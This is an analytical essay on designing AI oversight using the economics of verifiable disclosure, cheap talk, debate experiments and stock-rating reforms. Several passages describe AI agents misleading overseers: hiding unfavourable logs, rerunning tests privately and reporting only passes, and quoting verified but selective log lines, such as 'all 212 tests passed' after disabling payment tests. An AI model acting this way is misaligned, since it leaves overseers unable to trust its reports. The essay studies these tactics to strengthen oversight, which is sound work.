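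The effects of short answers can add up here as well. The guardrail withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm) by some threshold or more. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and each of 100 predictions raises the log-odds by 0.05. All of them pass, but if the increases simply add up, they raise the risk of harm from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 70. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk budget among the releases. With a budget of 0.5, each of the 100 predictions could add only 0.005. But the same predictor estimates these increases, so the budget fails if the predictor has learned to underestimate them.

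## Reports that must carry evidence the overseer can check

An overseer can stop an AI from benefiting from false claims by accepting only claims that come with proof, such as a log the AI cannot edit. The AI can still keep quiet or answer vaguely, but this rule gives her good reason to hold its silence against it.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses boxes of apples to explain why. A box holds up to 100 apples, the seller knows how many, and anything on the label must be true. A buyer who sees no label should assume that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three". If the label says "at least six", the buyer should assume that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven".

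The same reasoning works for an agent that had four modules to finish. Suppose that every total from 0 to 4 is equally likely, that the agent can prove its total without effort, and that it wants as much credit as possible. If no agent showed its proof, the overseer would credit each with two modules, the average. An agent that finished three or four would do better to show its proof. Once those agents do, a silent agent must have finished 0, 1 or 2 and gets credit for one, so an agent that finished two shows its proof as well. A silent agent then gets credit for half a module, so an agent that finished one also shows its proof. Only an agent that finished nothing has no reason to show its proof, so the overseer can infer that a silent agent's total is 0. Economists call this process unravelling.

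*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves the general result by comparing averages. An agent can always prove its exact total, so in equilibrium it never gets less credit than it deserves. A rational overseer gives the right credit on average, so if no agent gets less than it deserves, none can get more.

This argument also covers the shared example, because an AI that wants the state plus *b* never prefers a credit below the state to the state itself. The overseer's loss is therefore 0, even with a bias of 0.3, compared with 0.0833 in cheap talk and 0.054 under the best fixed rule. The strongly biased AI also gains, since its expected loss is *b*², or 0.09, instead of 0.173 when the overseer ignores it.

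Evidence also rules out babbling. Milgrom notes that a buyer could in principle resolve to ignore everything the salesman shows her, which would leave him no reason to show her anything useful. But she would have to disregard precise proof of something she cares about, so Milgrom excludes this case by requiring her to act in her own interest after every report. The same requirement doesn't exclude babbling in cheap talk, because random messages tell her nothing.

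### What unravelling needs

Unravelling requires that the overseer knows the AI has evidence, that showing it costs nothing, and that she takes silence as a sign that the evidence is unfavourable. Milgrom adds that she must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

The first requirement fails when an honest AI might have nothing to show. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers keep earnings forecasts to themselves when releasing them would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. One answer is that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding a bad forecast from a manager who has none. Suppose that an AI with a bias of 0.3 has no log 10% of the time, whatever the state. An AI that does have a log hides it if the state is below *x*, the credit that silence earns. That credit has to equal the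 average state among all silent AIs:

*x* = (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9*x* × *x*/2) / (0.1 + 0.9*x*).

The solution is about 0.24, so an AI that has done 0.2 of the work hides its log, and the overseer can't tell it from one that has lost its log. The overseer's loss is 0.0192, of which 0.0083 would remain even if every AI with a log showed it. A mildly biased AI hides much less. With *b* = 0.04, the overseer credits a silent AI with 0.47, far more than an AI that has done 0.1 of the work wants. An AI therefore hides its log only if it has done between about 0.39 and 0.47 of the work, and the overseer's loss is 0.0086.

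The overseer could announce that she will treat a missing log as proof that the AI did nothing. Every AI with a log would then show it, but she would badly underrate the AIs that had lost theirs, and with strong conflict her loss would rise to 0.0333. The best fixed credit for a missing log in that case is 0.24. Having separate software write the log every time would help more, because a missing log could then only mean that the AI had hidden it.

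### When proof is expensive

If showing evidence is burdensome, an AI will do it only when it has enough to gain. In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) study a certifier that measures quality exactly and wants to inform the public as well as it can, but relies on sellers to apply. Quality is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, applying costs a seller *c*, and each seller wants buyers to think its quality is as high as possible.

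If the certifier publishes exact scores, a seller of quality *x* gets *x* − *c* by applying. If only sellers below *x* stay away, buyers value an uncertified product at *x*/2. The seller is indifferent when *x* − *c* = *x*/2, so everyone below 2*c* stays away. With a cost of 0.4, only the top fifth applies. A pass/fail certificate with a pass mark of 0.5 attracts far more sellers. Buyers value a product at 0.75 with a pass and 0.25 without a certificate. The difference of 0.5 exceeds the cost, so everyone who can pass applies.

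| Certificate, at a cost of 0.4 | Who applies | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 0.0833 |
| Exact score | Top 20% | 0.0427 |
| Pass or fail at 0.5 | Top 50% | 0.0208 |
| Pass at 0.4, exact score from 0.8 | Top 60% | 0.0107 |

In the last scheme, which Harbaugh and Rasmusen call honors grading, a middling seller shares its grade with better ones, while the best sellers still get exact scores. Honors grading does better than the other schemes here, but pass/fail can beat it when low quality is more common and applying is expensive. Exact scores do better than pass/fail when applying is cheap, and in the uniform case the two do equally well when applying costs about 0.31.

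Coarse grades, unlike a cap on ratings in cheap talk, can reduce a rational overseer's loss because they bring in evidence she would otherwise not see. This argument does not apply if she can demand the evidence. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only five of 174 voluntary environmental labels from OECD countries gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels did. A company that invites outside developers to submit their models for an expensive audit might therefore do well to publish only which models passed, but it has no such reason to blur its own agent's logs if it already has them.

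### Readers who are not sceptical enough

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested how people handle evidence they can't fake. The 414 student subjects played as senders or receivers. The sender saw whether an urn was red or yellow, along with some balls drawn from it, each marked A, B, C or D. In the red urn, 45% of the balls were As and 10% were Ds, while in the yellow urn 10% were As and 45% were Ds. The sender could show balls to the receiver but not alter them. The receiver then stated how likely the urn was to be red, and the sender earned more the higher that number was.

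When senders could show every ball they had drawn, they showed only about two thirds of them. In theory, they could hide Ds, since receivers should treat a missing ball as a D anyway, but they hid other balls too. This often helped the senders, because receivers were too optimistic about missing balls. To avoid the same mistake, an overseer can have a script score each blank evidence field as the worst possible result, provided the evidence always exists.

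Even a sceptical overseer can be given vague proof if she has only a few possible actions. Suppose she either accepts or rejects the work, and accepts if she expects the share done to be at least 0.6. Every AI that has done at least 0.2 can prove only that it has done at least 0.2. The average share among these AIs is 0.6, so she accepts work from all of them, including the half that have done less than 0.6. An AI that has done 0.9 gains nothing by proving more, because she accepts its work either way. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies such games and gives conditions under which the sender, here the AI, does as well as if it had committed to a reporting rule in advance.

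A stricter form helps in this case because it rules out "at least 0.2", a true statement that misled the overseer about many of the AIs that used it. The AI must now either prove an exact share or leave the field blank. If the overseer accepted blanks, every AI could leave the field blank, the average share would be 0.5, and she would be wrong to accept. She therefore rejects blanks, and only an AI that has done 0.6 or more can get its work accepted.

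### Evidence that the AI picks

Logs are often too long to read, so the AI has to choose which parts to show. Milgrom shows that when a buyer can take in only *k* of a seller's *N* observations, there is an equilibrium in which the seller always reports the *k* most favourable. The buyer knows this and assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one she sees.

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a model is good or bad. There are ten tests. A good model passes each with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.2, independently of the others. If the AI may pick one result to show, it shows a pass whenever it has one. A good model almost always has at least one pass, and a bad model has one with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 0.89, so the pass favours "good" by only 1.12 to 1. If the overseer names the test beforehand, a pass favours "good" by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5 to 1. If good and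 bad models are equally common, a pass the AI picked raises the probability that the model is good from 50% to 53%, while a pass on a test the overseer named raises it to 82%.

Letting the AI show more results strengthens the evidence, but slowly. Three passes that the AI chose to show favour "good" by 3.1 to 1, which is weaker evidence than a single pass on a test the overseer named. Three passes on tests she named would favour it by 91 to 1.

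Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, find that rules limiting an informed party's choice over what it discloses can make disclosures more informative and lead to better decisions, though only under certain circumstances. Farina and colleagues explain why the best amount of choice need not be the smallest. With more results to choose from, a bad model can more often imitate a good one, but the overseer also learns more if the model still has no passing result to show.

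The table gives the overseer's error rate when good and bad models are equally common. The AI may show her one result from a set of tests she names, and she accepts the model if she sees a pass. On the harder tests, a good model passes with probability 0.5 and a bad one with probability 0.1.

| Tests the AI may choose from | Error rate, original tests | Error rate, harder tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 30% |
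| 2 | 18.5% | 22% |
| 3 | 24% | 20% |
| 5 | 34% | 22% |
| 10 | 45% | 33% |

A good model rarely fails one of the original tests, so letting models choose among tests mainly helps bad ones. A good model fails the harder tests half the time, and a choice of three gives it a fair chance to show that it is good. A choice of ten helps bad models too much, whether the tests are the original or the harder ones.

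The urn experiment shows a similar pattern. To measure how much the senders' choices revealed, Farina and colleagues calculated the correlation between the urn's colour and the best guess a perfectly rational receiver could have made. When senders could show three balls, the correlation was 0.73 if they had drawn three, 0.82 if they had drawn ten, and 0.39 if they had drawn fifty. The theoretical predictions were 0.69, 0.84 and 0.22.

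The senders with fifty balls revealed more than the theory predicted, largely because a minority did not try to mislead. Of these senders, 17% showed their best balls when the urn was red but often showed poor ones when it was yellow, although this earned them less. Farina and colleagues call them deception-averse. An overseer who can't count on an AI to be deception-averse should plan for it to reveal only as much as the theory predicts.

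Receivers understood that senders were selecting which ball to show, but underestimated how much this mattered. After seeing a single A, they put the chance of red at 0.82 on average if the sender had drawn one ball, which is almost exactly right, and at 0.64 if the sender had drawn fifty. If every sender had shown its best ball, the right answer for fifty draws would have been about 0.50, because fifty balls from either urn almost always include an A. Some senders were more honest, so the best answer was higher. Even allowing for this, receivers lowered their guesses for fifty draws by only about two thirds as much as they should have.

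These results count against the common report form that requires a fixed number of supporting citations. When senders had far more balls than they could show, they already showed nearly as many as they were allowed, so Farina and colleagues conclude that requiring them to show the maximum would change little. Similarly, an agent with a thousand log entries can fill three required evidence fields with its three most favorable entries.

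Naming a test in advance doesn't fully solve the problem if the AI can run it more than once. Suppose that a bad model has an independent 20% chance of passing each run, and that the AI runs the test five times in private and reports only the best result. The bad model can then report a pass 67% of the time, and the strength of the evidence falls from 4.5:1 to about 1.5:1. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender that publicly commits to one experiment but can secretly run others and disclose only some of the outcomes. The sender can't do as well as one that could fully commit if the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many extra experiments the sender can run, and the sender would be tempted to use them. The AI may therefore gain from a system that records every run, because this makes its evidence more credible.

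### When the overseer can check only one thing

An overseer may let the AI claim anything but have time to verify only part of what it says. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, give an example with two independent scores, each uniform from 0 to 1. The overseer wants to accept the AI's work if the scores add up to at least 1. The AI knows both scores and always wants her to accept, but she can check only one.

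If she ignores the AI, she can check the first score and accept if it is at least 1/2, which gives the wrong decision a quarter of the time. She does better if the AI chooses which score she checks and she accepts if that score is at least some threshold *z*, which should be above 1/2. She then wrongly rejects work when both scores are below *z* but add up to at least 1. On a square with one score along each side, these cases form a right-angled triangle with two sides of length 2*z* − 1. She wrongly accepts work when one score is at least *z* but the total is below 1, which gives two triangles with sides of length 1 − *z*. Her error rate is the total area:

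(2*z* − 1)²/2 + (1 − *z*)².

Her error rate is smallest when 2*z* − 1 = 1 − *z*, so *z* is 2/3 and the rate is 1/18 + 1/9, or 1/6. Letting the AI choose the score reduces her errors by a third, even though the AI always picks a score that suits it. She also sets a much higher standard than she would for a score she picked herself.

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule does better than the threshold rule, whatever the AI is allowed to say and however the overseer decides what to check. For example, suppose she should accept the work of an AI with scores of 0.6 and 0.6, but reject the work of two others, one with scores of 0.6 and 0.27 and the other with 0.27 and 0.6. Both bad AIs can make the same claim as the good one. If she rejects the claim, she is wrong about the good AI. If she checks the first score and finds 0.6, she can't tell the good AI from the first bad one, and if she checks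 the second score and finds 0.6, she can't tell it from the second bad one. Her chances of error in the three cases therefore add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein divide the regions where the threshold rule goes wrong, and other similar regions, into enough separate groups of three such cases to show that any rule has an average error of at least 1/6.

Choosing at random which score to check doesn't help in this example. Suppose the AI states both scores and the overseer tosses a coin to decide which one to check. An AI whose work falls short can state one score truthfully and inflate the other, and the overseer will miss the lie half the time. Since half of all cases fall short, her error rate is 1/4 again.

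Random checks do help in another of their examples. Each of three modules is equally likely to work or not, and the overseer wants to accept if at least two work, but she can test only one. If she asks the AI to name two working modules and tests one of them at random, only an AI with exactly one working module can fool her, and it succeeds half the time. Exactly one module works in three of the eight possible combinations, so her error rate is 3/16. The best rule without randomness is wrong in two of the eight combinations, an error rate of 1/4.

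These rules are also easier to keep than the commitments in the delegation models. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that, with two scores and a finite number of possible cases, the overseer can find an optimal rule that she is willing to follow after hearing the AI and making her check. In the threshold example, if the AI can offer only a 0.6, the overseer knows that the other score is below 2/3. For the work to be good enough, that score must be at least 0.4, and the chance of that is only 40%, so she rejects the work even without having promised to.

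### Two AIs with opposite aims

An overseer who doesn't discount selected evidence enough can bring in a second AI that gains when she rejects the first one's claim. In the ten-test example, suppose she treats the results she sees as a random sample. If the first AI shows her three passes, she takes the evidence to favour "good" by 91 to 1, when the correct figure is 3.1 to 1. If the second AI may also show three failures and does so, she takes the evidence to favour "bad" by 5.6 to 1, which is close to the correct figure of 4.6 to 1.

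The critic is less useful to an overseer who already interprets selected evidence correctly. If one AI is allowed to show up to six passes, and she knows it had ten results to choose from, she judges the model wrongly only 0.4% of the time. If two opposed AIs are each allowed to show three results, her error rate is 3.5%. A critic therefore makes up for a lack of scepticism, and it may help most when she doesn't know how much evidence the first AI had to choose from.

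In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this kind of contest as a way to oversee AI systems and tried it on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier trained to recognise a digit from a handful of pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, defended different digits and took turns revealing single pixels to the judge. Even a debater defending the wrong digit could reveal only real pixels from the image. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% when the pixels were random to 88.9% when the debaters chose them. With four, it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. Part of the gain may come from the judge's easier task in the debates, where it had to compare two digits instead of ten.

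*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested debates in which quotations served as evidence the judge could check. Two language models that had read a long story argued for different answers to a question about it, and the judge had not read the story. The debaters could write anything, but software marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the story word for word. Language models acting as judges chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% without any help. Human judges chose it 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

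Later experiments suggest that much of this benefit comes from the debaters' access to evidence that the judge lacks. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped weaker judges when the debaters had a text that the judges didn't. On other tasks, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone. On every kind of task, debate beat a single adviser randomly assigned to argue for a right or wrong answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues reported a similar advantage over a single adviser for people judging disputed factual claims. The case for debate is therefore strongest when the evidence is in a document that both sides can quote but the judge can't read in full.

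### True quotations that mislead

Checking quotations word for word stops an AI from inventing evidence, but the AI can still quote selectively. An agent reporting on its own conduct can quote the line "all 212 tests passed" from its log and leave out the next line, which records that it had switched off the payment tests. Software that checks the quotation against the log will still mark it as verified.

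When an AI chooses which sentence to quote from a log, the quotation is weaker evidence the longer the log is. Suppose that one sentence in ten sounds reassuring in the log of a good run, and one in 200 in the log of a bad run. If each log has 1,000 sentences and these occur independently, the log of a bad run still contains at least one reassuring sentence 99.3% of the time. The AI can therefore supply a verified, reassuring quotation almost as often after a bad run as after a good one, and the quotation favours a good run by less than 1.01 to 1. If the overseer had picked the sentence at random and it was reassuring, it would favour a good run by 20 to 1.

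The overseer can also ask for the lines around each quotation. This would reveal the missing payment tests if the AI had left out only the next line, but not if it had switched the tests off 600 lines earlier. A critic that had read the whole log could quote the line that switched them off, if it recognised the line's importance and had not already used all its quotations.

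## People limited to numbers or fixed ratings

Cheap-talk models assume that senders lie whenever it benefits them and that receivers know by how much. People in experiments do neither consistently. *Strategic Information Transmission: A Survey of Experiments and Theoretical Foundations* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017) reports that in almost every experiment with one sender and one receiver, messages reveal more than the most informative equilibrium predicts. Economists call this overcommunication. If people volunteer truths that the models predict they would withhold, restricting their messages might suppress information that the models don't account for.

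As the models predict, senders in the first such test, by Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji, conveyed more when their interests were closer to the receivers'. Cai and Wang later gave senders a bias so large that only babbling was an equilibrium. Senders still told the truth, and receivers believed them, more often than that equilibrium predicts, yet average earnings were close to those under babbling. Naive players on each side often met more strategic ones, so their honesty or trust brought no gain on average.

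Cai and Wang explain these results by how many steps ahead people think. The simplest sender tells the truth, and the simplest receiver believes it. A sender one step up expects to be believed, and so exaggerates. A receiver one step up discounts that exaggeration, so a sender two steps up exaggerates more. When the possible states are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, a sender two steps up always sends 9, which was by far the most common message.

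Fixed ratings don't prevent people from believing false claims. In a market experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz, sellers could rate an asset as low, medium or high quality, or send an empty message. Sellers had such a strong incentive to exaggerate that, in equilibrium, buyers would ignore the ratings. But buyers often believed inflated ratings and paid more than the asset was worth.

### A number slider against a text box

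Most of these experiments made senders pick a number or a label, which might have caused the overcommunication. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, tested this by changing only the kind of message senders could send. In equilibrium, a biased sender reveals only a range, such as "above −80". A sender who has to pick one number can't easily say that without choosing at random from within the range or sharing a convention with the receiver about what each number stands for. Adding something to the true number is simpler, and it reveals more. Minozzi and Woon therefore expected senders who could write freely to behave more as the theory predicts.

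Seventy-four people, mostly students at the University of Pittsburgh, played 1,110 rounds in all. In each round, a sender saw a random whole number from −100 to 100 and sent a message to a receiver, who then chose a number from the same range. The receiver earned 320 points minus the distance between the chosen number and the true one. The sender earned 320 points minus the distance between the chosen number and a target, which was the true number plus a bias of 80 or 40. In three sessions, senders set a slider to a number, and in the other three they typed into an open text box.

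On the 0-to-1 scale of the shared example, biases of 80 and 40 become 0.4 and 0.2. The payoffs use plain distance instead of squared distance, but the receiver's best guess within a range is still its midpoint, so the same boundaries apply. With a bias of 80, the only equilibrium is babbling, and the receiver always chooses 0. A bias of 40 also allows an equilibrium with two messages, divided at −80. The receiver chooses −90 after the lower message and 10 after the higher one.

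Receivers guessed the true number more accurately with text than with the slider, the opposite of what Minozzi and Woon expected. The correlation between the true number and the receiver's choice was 0.64 with text and 0.47 with the slider. It would have been about 0.37 across both biases if everyone had played the most informative equilibrium. The receivers' average error was 39.0 points with text and 43.6 with the slider, compared with about 45.5 in that equilibrium.

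The table shows the two biases separately. The predicted errors come from the equilibria, and the other figures from Minozzi and Woon's regressions. For the text box, the last two columns cover only messages that contained a number.

| Bias and channel | Predicted error | Actual error | Number sent when the truth is 0 | Rise in that number per point of truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, slider | 50 | 49.9 | 63 | 0.16 |
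| 80, text | 50 | 47.3 | 46 | 0.63 |
| 40, slider | 41 | 37.2 | 58 | 0.63 |
| 40, text | 41 | 29.8 | 29 | 0.87 |

Senders exaggerated in both conditions, but less when they typed their numbers. With the slider and a bias of 80, the message rose by only 0.16 on average for each one-point increase in the true value. It would have risen by about 0.65 if senders had always added 80 and stopped at 100, so the lower figure means that many senders chose high numbers almost regardless of what they had seen. Receivers in this condition moved their choices about 29 points away from 0 on average, but they were no more accurate than if they had ignored every message and chosen 0.

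The smaller error with text is less certain than the averages suggest. A receiver's earnings depend only on the error, and text raised them by $0.14 a round with the larger bias and by $0.39 with the smaller one, at 20 points to the dollar. Neither gain was statistically distinguishable from zero once Minozzi and Woon allowed for differences between sessions and people. Only senders clearly gained from text, earning $1.16 more when the bias was 80. The experiment therefore gives no sign that limiting senders to numbers protects receivers, but it doesn't firmly establish that the limit harms them.

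Senders could gain without receivers losing because some choices were bad for both. Suppose the truth is 0 and the bias is 80, so the receiver's ideal choice is 0 and the sender's is 80. A choice of −30 is 30 away from the receiver's ideal and 110 away from the sender's. A choice of 30 is just as far from the receiver's ideal but only 50 away from the sender's. Any choice between 0 and 80 is efficient, meaning that moving it can help one side only by hurting the other. With the larger bias, text raised the share of efficient choices by 17 percentage points, from about 45%.

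### What senders wrote

Three research assistants coded the 570 text messages. Although senders could have been vague, about 72% of the messages named a precise value. Another 13% were loose descriptions such as "a medium positive number", and 11% contained nothing relevant. Only 4% gave an interval, the kind of message that is expected in equilibrium and that the text box was meant to make easy. Senders became more exact as the session went on.

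Some senders used the box to argue as well as to report. They appealed to fairness in 16% of messages and to their own honesty in 11%. Nearly a quarter of messages named both the number that was best for the receiver and the number that was best for the sender, whereas a slider can send only one number. Minozzi and Woon estimate that receivers, but not senders, earned more when messages mentioned honesty, and that senders, but not receivers, earned more when messages mentioned the sender's own ideal number. Minozzi and Woon made no predictions about these tactics in advance, and senders chose when to use them, so these patterns don't show what effect any particular phrase had.

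The numbers in text messages were also more accurate than those on the slider. One possible reason is that text senders who didn't want to give a number could write something else, while slider senders had to pick one. Minozzi and Woon suggest that a precise statement may mean more when the sender could have been vague. But the comparison leaves out the text senders who avoided numbers, and those who remained may simply have been more honest.

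Each condition had only three sessions of 10 to 16 people, so one unusual group could noticeably shift the comparison. Every session began with 15 rounds at a bias of 80 and ended with 15 at a bias of 40, so part of the improvement at the smaller bias may come from practice. This order doesn't favour text over numbers, since it was the same for both. Minozzi and Woon conclude that limits on strategic reasoning explain overcommunication better than a dislike of lying, which they would expect to be the same in any medium. That inference is weak, because they also suggest that lying may take more effort in one medium than in another.

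### Letting the sender decline to answer

A text box changes many things at once, so it can't show the effect of any single message. Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*, added just one message, "I won't tell you". The sender learned whether a hidden number was above 50, and the receiver could guess high, guess low or take a safe option. The receiver earned 30 points for a correct guess, 20 for the safe option, and 0 or 8 for a wrong guess. In the first game, the sender earned 30 if the receiver took the safe option, 20 if she guessed correctly, and 0 or 8 if she guessed wrongly. The sender therefore did best if the receiver stayed unsure, and did better if she believed the truth than if she believed a lie.

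When senders could only say "high" or "low", they told the truth 85% of the time, and receivers acted on a truthful message in 66% of rounds. When senders could also decline to answer, they declined 45% of the time, and receivers acted on a truthful message in only 21% of rounds. Receivers' average earnings fell from 24.96 to 19.29, less than the 20 they could have guaranteed by always playing safe. Senders didn't gain from the option to decline either (19.75 without it and 19.48 with it), because receivers often guessed wrongly instead of playing safe.

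Lai and Lim designed the game to test an idea from the economist Joseph Farrell. Suppose senders always tell the truth, and then one uses a message nobody has used before. Farrell argues that the receiver should believe the new message if the senders it describes, and no others, would gain from being believed. "I won't tell you" describes a sender who might have either answer. In the first game, both kinds of sender gain if the receiver takes it that way and plays safe, so the refusal is credible and truthful reporting breaks down.

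In a second game, only a sender with a high number gained from the safe option. A refusal should suggest that the number is high, so the receiver has no reason to play safe. When senders could refuse, the share of rounds with a truthful message and a correct response fell from 55% to 39%, but with only four independent groups in each condition, this difference could easily be chance. Senders with high numbers refused 58% of the time, and those with low numbers 31%. Receivers also trusted the remaining claims more, acting on a claim of "high" 80% of the time instead of 62%.

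Removing an option therefore helped the overseer a great deal in the first game. But the senders in that game wanted to conceal the answer, while the AI in the shared example wants the overseer to believe the state is higher than it is. Forcing such an AI to answer gives it no reason to be truthful. Lai and Lim's senders also always knew the answer, so the two-message version never forced a sender to guess.

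Experiments in which senders want to exaggerate suggest the opposite. Blume, Lai and Lim describe one by Wood, in which the state was a number from 1 to 5 and the sender wanted the receiver to choose a higher number. Receivers learned more when senders could use three vague messages, such as "the state is 1, 2, or 3", as well as the five exact ones. In an experiment by Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters, leaders who knew that a joint project had a middling return had reason to make it look high. They often claimed that it was high when they could send only exact messages, but sent vague ones instead when those were available. Since leaders with high returns usually said so, the other players could have worked out that a vague message meant "middling", but they didn't.

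Whether an evasive option deprives the overseer of information therefore depends on what the sender would otherwise have said. In Lai and Lim's first game, refusals mostly replaced true statements, while in the experiment by Serra-Garcia and colleagues, vague statements replaced lies.

A tighter limit can also help when it keeps each sender to a subject on which it has no reason to lie. In *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Lai, Lim and Wang (2015) had two senders report to a receiver on a state with two parts, each with two possible values. Each sender agreed with the receiver about only one part. When the senders could recommend any of the four possible actions, they revealed some of the truth. When each could speak only about the part on which it agreed with the receiver, they followed the fully revealing equilibrium far more often, although in theory the wider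 choice of messages should have worked just as well.

### Five stock ratings become three

Outside the laboratory, US brokers made a similar change to their stock ratings in the early 2000s. Their analysts advise investors on which shares to buy or sell, but the brokers also earn investment banking fees from some of the companies being rated. Regulators feared that this made the ratings too favourable. Two sets of rules (NASD 2711 and NYSE 472) and a legal agreement called the Global Settlement were meant to reduce the influence of investment banking on research, according to an earlier version of Wang and Kadan's *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*. The rules applied to all brokers and the Settlement to the ten biggest, according to Madureira's *Conflicts of Interest, Regulations, and Stock Recommendations* (2004).

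Many brokers also replaced their five-level rating scale, which typically ran from "strong buy" to "strong sell", with a three-level one. The share of recommendations that used a five-level scale fell from 85% before the Settlement to less than 20% afterwards.

*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) compared ratings before and after these changes. Optimistic ratings became rarer and more informative, while neutral and pessimistic ratings became more common and less informative. Overall, the recommendations became less informative to investors. Analysts whose firms did business with a company were no longer more likely than others to rate it favourably, but they were still reluctant to rate it unfavourably.

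*Regulating the Financial Analysis Industry* reports that the share of "buy" ratings fell by 14% in the US and "sell" ratings rose by 7.6%. After a European directive on conflicts of interest, the share of "buy" ratings there fell by 4.5% and "sell" ratings rose by 2%. The European figures can't show what the US rules would have done without a new scale, because conflicts affected far fewer ratings in Europe to begin with, 2% compared with 60% in the US.

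Merging labels can't by itself explain why optimistic ratings became rarer. Suppose a broker rates 25 stocks "strong buy", 40 "buy", 30 "hold" and 5 "sell". If it merges the top two ratings, 65 stocks are rated "buy", and the share of optimistic ratings is unchanged. To reduce that number to 45, analysts must move 20 stocks to "hold". "Buy" then becomes more informative because it is more selective, while "hold" becomes less informative because it now includes stocks that analysts like as well as those they would previously have rated "hold" as a warning. Kadan and colleagues found this pattern, which could have resulted from pressure from the new rules or from analysts using the new scale differently.

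The overall loss of information is easier to connect with the coarser scale, because investors could no longer distinguish "strong buy" from "buy". Rules that reduce conflicts of interest should by themselves make ratings more informative. If they did, the coarser scale must have removed more information than was lost overall. But the rules may also have led brokers to do less research or analysts to write more cautiously, and comparing ratings before and after the rules can't separate these effects.

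Earlier evidence suggests that a short scale doesn't eliminate optimism. Ho and Harris (1998), in *Market Reactions to Messages from Brokerage Ratings Systems*, studied scales with three, four and five levels before the reforms and found more upgrades than downgrades on all of them. However, optimism around mergers and share issues later fell, mainly among analysts whose firms adopted three ratings at the time of the reforms. The shorter scale may have helped, but brokers weren't assigned their scales at random. Many of the large firms that switched also came under the Settlement, so its stricter terms may explain some of the difference.

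Investors who took ratings literally had the most to gain from less inflated ones. *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2004) used trading data from before the reforms and found that large investors didn't react unusually to "buy" ratings and sold after "hold" ratings, as if they read each rating as lower than its label. Small investors took the labels literally. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed studies of the reforms and found that they generally linked the new rules to better recommendations. The ratings could still have lost information overall, since a rating can become less biased and less precise at the same time.

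Analysts soon began making finer distinctions again. *Who Benefits from Analyst "Top Picks"?* reports that after the Settlement they extensively used a "top pick" label for the stocks they felt surest about. These stocks proved better investments than ordinary "buy" recommendations and prompted more trading, so the label conveyed information that the three ratings left out. But top picks were also more likely to be investment banking clients, and only institutional investors could tell the good ones from the bad.

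## Language models as biased advisers

Like the people in these experiments, language models reveal more than the most informative equilibrium predicts. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the sender's part in the game from the shared example, with biases from 0 to 0.12. Each prompt stated the true number to six decimal places and the model's bias, explained the model's payoff, and asked for one short message in any wording. Some prompts told the model to maximize its own payoff, some stressed honesty, and some did neither. With later additions, the test produced 39,569 messages.

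The overseer was a program that learned from a sample of each model's messages which states usually went with which messages. It then estimated the state behind messages it had not seen. The table shows how informative the messages were, measured by normalized mutual information, which is the share of the uncertainty about the state that a message removes. It ranges from 0 for babbling to 1 for messages that always reveal which twentieth of the scale the state is in.

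| Bias | Messages in the best equilibrium | Informativeness in that equilibrium | Informativeness of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The averages leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the format rules in 16.4% of its messages.

The models mostly sent only a number, equal to the true state plus their bias. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5% of the numbers were within 0.002 of that sum. An overseer who has seen enough of these messages can subtract the bias and recover the state. With a bias of 0.04, the models' median loss was 0.00164, barely more than the 0.0016 they would have lost if she had always found the exact state. This implies that her loss was about 0.00004, compared with 0.0132 in the best equilibrium. A constant exaggeration is equally easy to subtract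 whatever its size, so the decline in the last column suggests that the models added the bias less consistently when it was large.

The models therefore behaved like the people who think one step ahead and expect to be believed. They behaved almost the same way whether their instructions stressed honesty or maximizing their own payoff.

These results show that the messages were informative, but not that the models were honest. If "0.54" is a claim about a state of 0.50, it is false. But the overseer was choosing a number on the same scale, so "0.54" could also be a recommendation, in which case it accurately reports the model's preferred number.

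### Why the exaggeration did not escalate

The exaggeration could not escalate as it does in cheap talk, because each message was a separate request and no model had information about how the software had interpreted its earlier ones. Since the overseer adapted to the model but it couldn't adapt in return, the model was in much the same position as an AI that commits to a reporting rule in advance, for which precise reports are best.

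Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that vagueness would not have helped the models against the reader in their experiment, so the experiment doesn't show what the models would do when vagueness helps.

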